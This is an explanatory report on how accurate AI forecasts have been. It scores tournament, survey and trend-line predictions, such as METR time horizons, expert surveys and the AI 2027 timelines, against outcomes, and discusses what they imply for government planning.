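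Sceptics are scarce in such collections partly because they had less reason to write. Most early AI papers give no date for human-level AI, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress didn't bother to say so. Journalists and later writers then repeat the most striking predictions. One often-repeated example comes from a 1970 Life magazine article, which quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless with facts, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Far fewer people quote *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which told Fortune readers about "the colossal job that remains to be done".

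In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first group was wrong, but the largest group expected it after 2022. The famous quotations give the misleading impression that nearly everyone was in the first group.

The usual list of failures also lumps together predictions about machines and predictions about jobs. Simon was largely right about work, even though he expected machines to advance decades sooner than they did. Hinton came close on what machines would be able to do but was badly wrong about the effect on work. An official who discounts every AI forecast because "they said that in the 1960s" would therefore be correcting some forecasts for an error they don't contain. The old optimism about capability is a reason to doubt long-range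 forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. It is a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of what next year's models will be able to do, and some recent forecasts of that kind have been too low.

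## Short-range forecasts scored against results

Simon and Hinton gave dates but no probabilities, so people can still argue about how wrong they were. Forecasting tournaments leave less room for argument because the organisers score every probability against the outcome.

### The Brier score

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

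Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is 0 for a perfect forecast, 1 for a wrong forecast made with complete certainty, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, whatever the outcome. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a group of experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84.

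Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Reporting 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% worsens it to 0.25.

Scoring forecasts against results is less good at separating small probabilities. The experts thought olympiad gold was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet they scored only slightly better. A fourfold difference in probability would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on insurance against an event.

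### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on the AI results:

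| Result reached | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four. This is hard to attribute to bad luck, although the four were not independent tests, because better language models drove the results on all of them.

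The way the olympiad question was set up also makes forecasters look worse. They had to predict the year in which AI would win gold, so the organisers could score the question in 2025 only because the event came early. If AI had fallen short, the question would still be open, and the people who expected gold much later would not yet have a bad score. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates this problem using 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Only 35 had resolved early in this way, but including them visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasters appeared. The bias doesn't explain the misses on MATH and MMLU, because those forecasts were for scores in 2024 and could be checked then, whatever the scores were.

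The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

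Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on such questions.

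Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose one person gives 40% to an event, another gives 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, but their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. But the tournament's pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule only weakly, and there was no sign that they beat the trend. Pooling could not have corrected the olympiad forecast, since nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

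A good overall forecasting record can hide a bias in one field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which pooled probabilities generally matched how often events occurred. In some of the most consequential areas, however, the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

The organisers had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but the correlations between participants' scores and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. This doesn't rule out a link, because luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions and would weaken a real correlation. For now, though, officials can't use forecasters' accuracy on 2024 to decide whose forecasts for 2050 to trust.

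### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group created the MATH benchmark, had also seen AI outperform a forecast before the tournament ended. In August 2021 he commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The best AI score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

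Forecasters expected AI to score 57% on MMLU, and it reached 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a test of video understanding, but slower on a test of whether image-recognition programs could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) concluded that AI's capabilities had improved faster than forecast and its robustness more slowly.

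The MATH forecasts missed partly because of bad luck. Google's record score of 50.3% appeared on the day the forecasts came due, and had it appeared a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better. The website also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had paid a separate group with a good record about $2,500 to forecast MATH without that limit, and it gave roughly a 75% chance that the score in 2026 would still be below 50.3%. Steinhardt's own judgement was no better, since he had thought the original forecasts aggressive when he first saw them.

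He then registered forecasts of his own for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he ranked Metaculus about level with himself, ahead of the tournament's experts, who were ahead of its superforecasters. (Two questions are thin evidence for a ranking, and he had to judge the tournament's forecasts for 2024 before their results were in.)

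The experts may have done better partly because they followed the news in their own field, which a generalist can learn to do. In the tournament's opening round, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on the top score on the MATH benchmark passing 55% by 2024, even though Google reported a score of 50.3% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts sharply in the final round.

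### Forecasts for 2025

The forecasts in the next large test look much better. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The last column below shows the error as a percentage of the actual change over the year, so a forecast of no change would score 100%.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Error as share of change |
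|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 27% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 2% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 56% |

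By this measure, the forecasters who expected 12.7% on MATH in 2022 missed 87% of the change.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast makes the group look more accurate than it was, because two errors cancelled out. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored about 24%. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median among those who answered after it was around 10% above. OpenAI also announced a score of about 72% on SWE-bench, so people who answered later had much less change left to predict.

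Some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend in Cybench scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model can hack would invite scrutiny. This assumption about company behaviour made their forecasts of capability inaccurate.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained it 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, which is excellent calibration. For revenue, the figure was 58%.

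The revenue forecast was too low because its starting figure was out of date and forecasters underestimated growth, which contributed roughly equally to the miss. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting point, but that relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Anyone preparing a budget can fix this kind of error by updating the data. The median forecaster expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Actual revenue multiplied by almost 4.8, to $30.4 billion.

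AI Digest recruited participants mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. As Epoch points out, they were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group, yet they still underestimated revenue by half. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

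Here too, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same on short-range forecasts as people who expected them later. Some individuals from the early camp still did very well. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the SWE-bench score reached 74.5% by the middle of the year, instead of the predicted 85%. Raising every AI forecast because people underestimated AI in 2022 would have made this one less accurate.

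### Results from 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first results of a monthly forecasting survey that began in the summer of 2025. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. Most of the survey's questions are still open, but a few of the events it covers have already happened, sooner than the panel expected.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest task, in human working time, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record can only rise, and METR's 50% horizon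 has since grown to about a working week, so the 80% figure has almost certainly passed both medians.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made a similar mistake about the 50% horizon. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of about 40 hours or more. By March she already thought 24 hours looked too low, and November's result was near the top of her range.

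AI progress in mathematics was faster still. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, with a prize of $1 million each. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 6% a year, or less than a 10% chance of it happening by November 2026.

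Judging the whole panel by this would be unfair, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be settled in 2026 only if it has already happened. The Metaculus data has the same bias. A fair test will also include the panel's other forecasts for 2030 and 2040, and some of the events it thought likely may never happen.

Forecasts about ordinary tasks have been closer to the results. In January Cotra listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by December, and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics. It had solved the hardest problem at that summer's olympiad, and it had proved enough open results that she considered the harder prediction, a paper good enough for a top journal, beaten "in spirit". But she found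 no clear example of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding for 100 guests was far beyond it. Overall she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She scored her own predictions, with help from two AI models, and several of her verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the question.

### The panel's misreported 23%

The panel's best-known figure was described wrongly when first published. The organisers set out scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and reported that experts saw a 23% chance of the rapid one, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer drugs on its own. Aigazine, a news site, repeated this as "23% odds". But the organisers had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched each scenario.

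A scenario's expected share of the vote is different from its probability of winning. One panellist might be certain that 23% of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario, which means it can't be the most popular of the three. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, although only the second thinks the rapid scenario could win. Similarly, an election candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

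The phrase "most closely" also meant that panellists might choose the rapid scenario as the nearest match even if AI wrote superb novels but cured no diseases, so even the probability that they choose it would overstate the probability that it comes true. The organisers corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected. The mistake doesn't affect the panel's numerical forecasts, such as those for METR's time horizon, but a finance ministry that had put a 23% chance of rapid AI into its risk register would have been using a probability that nobody had given.

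### Better forecasters or easier questions?

The improvement between 2022 and 2025 is too large to be all luck. A shorter deadline doesn't explain it either, because Steinhardt's first forecasts also looked less than a year ahead. By 2025, forecasters had seen scores on several benchmarks rise from low to high within a year or two. Many had presumably learned not to treat a low score as evidence that a test would stay hard.

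The survey's questions were also easier to forecast than those in Steinhardt's contest. Only a few systems had attempted MATH when the contest began, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. SWE-bench had a longer history, and its score was already 72%, which left at most 28 points to gain. FrontierMath, a new test with scores near zero, was the survey's closest equivalent to MATH, and respondents who answered before o3 again forecast too low.

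Steinhardt's professional forecasters also covered politics and economics, while the 2025 survey attracted people who followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. When optimistic forecasters are right in a year of fast progress, it's hard to tell whether the reason was skill or optimism. To find out, the same people would have to answer comparable questions over several years, including one of slow progress. The expert panel is due to run until 2028.

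The missed forecasts of 2026 suggest that forecasters have become better at extending trends but not at noticing when a trend speeds up. Extending trends is useful, since individuals in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat a rule that did only that. But officials can get much of the same benefit by extending the trends themselves with up-to-date data.

AI may soon supply many of these forecasts itself. In late 2025 Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI's Brier scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the humans'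 forecasts dated from 2024, so the two groups had not competed at the same time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. A live contest avoids this problem, and in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* Wilson (2026) reported one in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin far too small to be significant.

### From test scores to economic effects

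The 2025 survey and *AI 2027* each came close on either test scores or revenue, but not both. The survey's participants were fairly close on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by half. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on software tests than occurred, but its revenue forecast for OpenAI was nearly right, at $18 billion against about $20 billion.

One reason is that benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks. RE-Bench gives a model a few self-contained problems and quick feedback on each attempt, whereas researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and many projects at once. A model can beat the human reference score on RE-Bench without being able to do those researchers' work.

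Buying decisions are another source of error. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among ten forecasts made in 2025. One of the missed forecasts was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents that complete the purchase. Shopping agents already existed, so the forecast depended mainly on whether retailers and customers would use them. The carbon-capture forecasts of 2022 failed for much the same reason.

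Revenue is closer to an economic effect than a test score is, but it measures only what customers pay. The $30.4 billion in revenue that surprised forecasters in 2025 was about a thousandth of American output, and some of it came from customers abroad. Revenue doesn't show whether a law firm that bought a subscription now handles more cases, or whether it cut other software spending to pay for it.

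Officials also need conditional forecasts, which are harder to make than the ones in these tournaments. A labour ministry wants to know how much unemployment would rise if AI could do most office work, and how much a wage-insurance scheme would reduce the damage. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question how well human or AI forecasting skill carries over from ordinary questions to conditional ones. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because there is no result if the condition is never met, and if it is met, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

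Forecasts on simpler questions about jobs can at least be checked. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies will have a year's experience or less in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The median expert expects that share to stay close to its current low level, and some panellists name AI as a cause. The 2026 figure will show whether the forecast for that year was right, but not whether AI was a cause, because companies can also stop hiring juniors when interest rates rise.

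## Long-range forecasts from researchers and trend lines

Someone who starts work in 2026 will probably retire around 2070, so a pension ministry needs forecasts that reach further than next year's benchmark scores. The main long-range forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers and from extended trend lines. Hardly any have reached their target dates, so nobody can score them against outcomes as tournament organisers do. An official can still check whether the forecasts are consistent with one another, and how much they change when someone rewords the question or revises the test.

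### From 2060 to 2047 in one year

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In 2022 the 50% date had been 2060, only one year different from the 2016 result.

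ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in the year or so before the 2023 survey and probably explain much of the change. But for the 32 tasks that both surveys asked about, the expected date came only one year closer on average, and for eleven of them it moved later. The difference is partly a matter of scale, since a task expected within ten years can't come thirteen years closer. Still, the difference suggests that researchers had changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it would do next.

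In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described this as the most recent large expert survey, so an official who cites its 2047 forecast is citing opinions from 2023. They noted that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. The gap is partly due to definitions, because the survey asked about high-level machine intelligence, which is a harder standard than AGI and includes tasks such as wiring a new house. The company leaders also had newer information than the survey respondents and a commercial interest in AI.

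### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked 774 of the researchers about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. That was 48 years earlier than the previous year's forecast of 2164, but still 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence.

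The two dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. For both questions, researchers were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Yet the dates were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away.

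Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking through a surgeon's whole job may bring up difficulties that people overlook when asked about "every task". Only the question about tasks included an assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so some people answering the question about occupations may have allowed for a war. Others may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. That mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it too when they describe the 2116 forecast as requiring economic deployment.

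The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

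| What researchers answered in 2023 | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, naming years | about 2040 |
| Every task, both formats combined | 2047 |
| Every task, giving probabilities | about 2057 |
| Every occupation | 2116 |

A pension ministry could take any of these dates from the same survey. Under the first, today's new workers would spend about thirty years of their careers in an economy where machines could do everything, while under the last they would retire decades before machines reached that point. The shift towards earlier dates is better supported, because even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

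Who answers matters too. Respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others.

### Milestones that researchers put too late

AI has already reached a few of the survey's milestones. Researchers expected it to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, three years after the survey. A strict reader might not count this, because a mathematician worked with Claude on the proof, but 2050 now looks far too late for this kind of result.

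Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs, but AI has since advanced furthest in those fields. Frey and Osborne's model was wrong in much the same way ten years earlier. Experts may overrate the difficulty of work they know well, or they may have expected work that is hard for people to be hard for machines too.

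Only the milestones that arrived early can be scored so far, so they don't show that the survey's other dates are too late. The same researchers put the wiring of a new house 17 years away, in 2040, and nobody can tell yet whether that date is too early or too late.

Some forecasts can't be scored even after their dates have passed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could feasibly do 21.5% of the tasks people were paid for, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year date passed in 2023, but the 40% forecast can't be checked because there is no accepted list of all paid tasks, and no accepted test of whether a machine could feasibly do each one.

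### How METR measures the length of a task

Trend lines are based on measurements rather than opinions, and the most influential one tracks METR's time horizon. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the typical time taken by those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

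METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and AI usually finishes several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so the model doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

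The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who knew the code would often need less time. The tasks are also more self-contained than most paid work, and a computer can usually check the results. In follow-up work, METR found that models performed much worse when it judged their output as a whole. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so models could have a horizon of a week in software and an hour or less in another trade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often post the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. But METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

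In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its test, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those since 2024. The best model in that revision had a horizon of 5.3 hours. By November the figure was about a working week, which amounts to nearly three doublings in a year, or one every four months. (METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks by then, so the two figures come from different tests. On one of the new tasks, marking philosophical arguments, models did worse than people, as Newsroom America reported.)

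### Seven months or four

Over five years (60 months), a task length that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(60/d), which is about 380 if it doubles every seven months and about 33,000 if it doubles every four.

| Doubling time | Growth in five years | A one-week horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original figure) | 380 times | 8 working years |
| 196 days (the same trend, unrounded) | 640 times | 13 working years |
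| 4 months (roughly the past year's pace) | 33,000 times | 650 working years |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 1.5 million times | 30,000 working years |

Just rounding 196 days up to seven months removes two fifths of the projected growth. The lower rows are meaningless, because no one could time a person on a task that would take 650 years. A finance ministry can't use a trend like this to predict how capable AI will be in 2031.

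The ministry can get a steadier answer by asking when AI will be able to do tasks of a given length. Suppose it cares about tasks that take a person one working year, about fifty times the present horizon. Reaching that length takes 5.6 more doublings, which would last until the spring of 2030 if each takes seven months, until late 2028 at four months, and until the spring of 2028 at 89 days. The forecast task lengths for 2031 differ by a factor of thousands, but the forecast dates for this milestone differ by only two years.

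It isn't clear which length would matter for the economy, or whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) relies mainly on internal data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI for research. Naam compares the length of real task that models complete 80% of the time with the length implied by METR's trend. He infers the implied length from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. It is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

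If the gap stayed constant at 33 times, real work would lag the benchmark by only about 20 months, because 33 times is about five doublings at four months each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. If the gap keeps widening, a forecast for office work based on that trend could be wrong by many years. June to October is a short period, though, and staff may hand over messier work as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

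### Where the measurements come from

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, planned to forecast AI milestones but audited the available evidence instead. He collected public data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Predicting capability from computing power requires systems for which both are known, but only seven of the 62 had both a METR 50% horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. None of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a METR measurement. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no estimate of computing power.

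Costa also tested whether forecasters can join results from successive versions of a test. He compared the old and new scores of the seven models that METR had measured both before and after its January revision. A model that scored one doubling higher on the old test scored about 1.2 doublings higher on the new one, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. Progress across the same models therefore looks faster on the new test.

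METR's figures fit this. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old test and 131 on the new one. Dividing 165 by 1.2 gives about 137, so the stretched scale could account for most of the difference. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, though it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Over five years, a doubling time of 131 days gives about seven times as much growth as one of 165 days. A forecaster who adopted the new figure might think AI progress had sped up, when much of the change came from the choice of tasks.

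The evidence also comes mostly from one source, METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. He calculates that this concentration makes the record equivalent to fewer than two independent sources of equal size. If METR's tasks happen to suit current models, many forecasts are wrong in the same direction. Costa does not blame METR, whose openness about its methods made the audit possible, and he does not conclude that forecasting AI is hopeless. His sample is a selection, so the percentages don't describe all AI systems. Seven models are also too few to measure the stretch precisely, and he estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 31 models.

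*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects that there is no good scale of AI capability. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but no unit of AI progress is constant in this way. Moving from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller advance than moving from 100 hours to 200. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether AI "is improving exponentially", but it matters less to a labour ministry, which mainly needs to know what work AI can do and at what price.

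### Twice the pace at Anthropic

AI companies hold much more data than the public does. In the autumn of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training computing and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks of the kind computers can mark.

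The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

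*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guesses AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In favour of the estimate, METR took no payment from Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is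 an unlikely explanation. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The steady acceleration appears once the graph includes unreleased models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace would imply for Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

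1. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. If each contributes one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four with no extra growth in computing takes three units from methods. Cotra's own range is two to three times the old rate.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing. If the two matter equally, output varies with the square root of labour, so tripling it with the same computers takes nine times the labour.
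3. The easy improvements go first. Keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But the result depends heavily on the first number. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and research labour would have to be worth a little over three times as much, before allowing for harder problems.

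Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, because better models would speed up the development of their successors. What she calls a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Relying on that forecast means assuming that a trend in twelve months of partly secret data from one company will continue and strengthen. The older trend lines depended on the assumption that AI would contribute little to its own development, which now looks like the worse of the two assumptions.

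### *AI 2027* against events

The scenario *AI 2027* gives more specific dates than any other well-known long-range forecast. It describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of measurable progress from about 65% of the scenario's pace to about 75%. At 65%, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

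The group has since repeatedly revised its forecasts, which cover two milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once the company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

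| When published | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automation to superintelligence (the scenario) | During 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, all the forecasters | Likely during 2027 |

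Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give four reasons for the change in April. They had added new models, shortened their estimate of the doubling time and switched to METR's revised test, which made progress look faster. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model seemed so impressive. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

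By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's original method had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, but better modelling and evidence made the group somewhat more confident in them.

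Five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They published quickly and warned that the model might contain errors.

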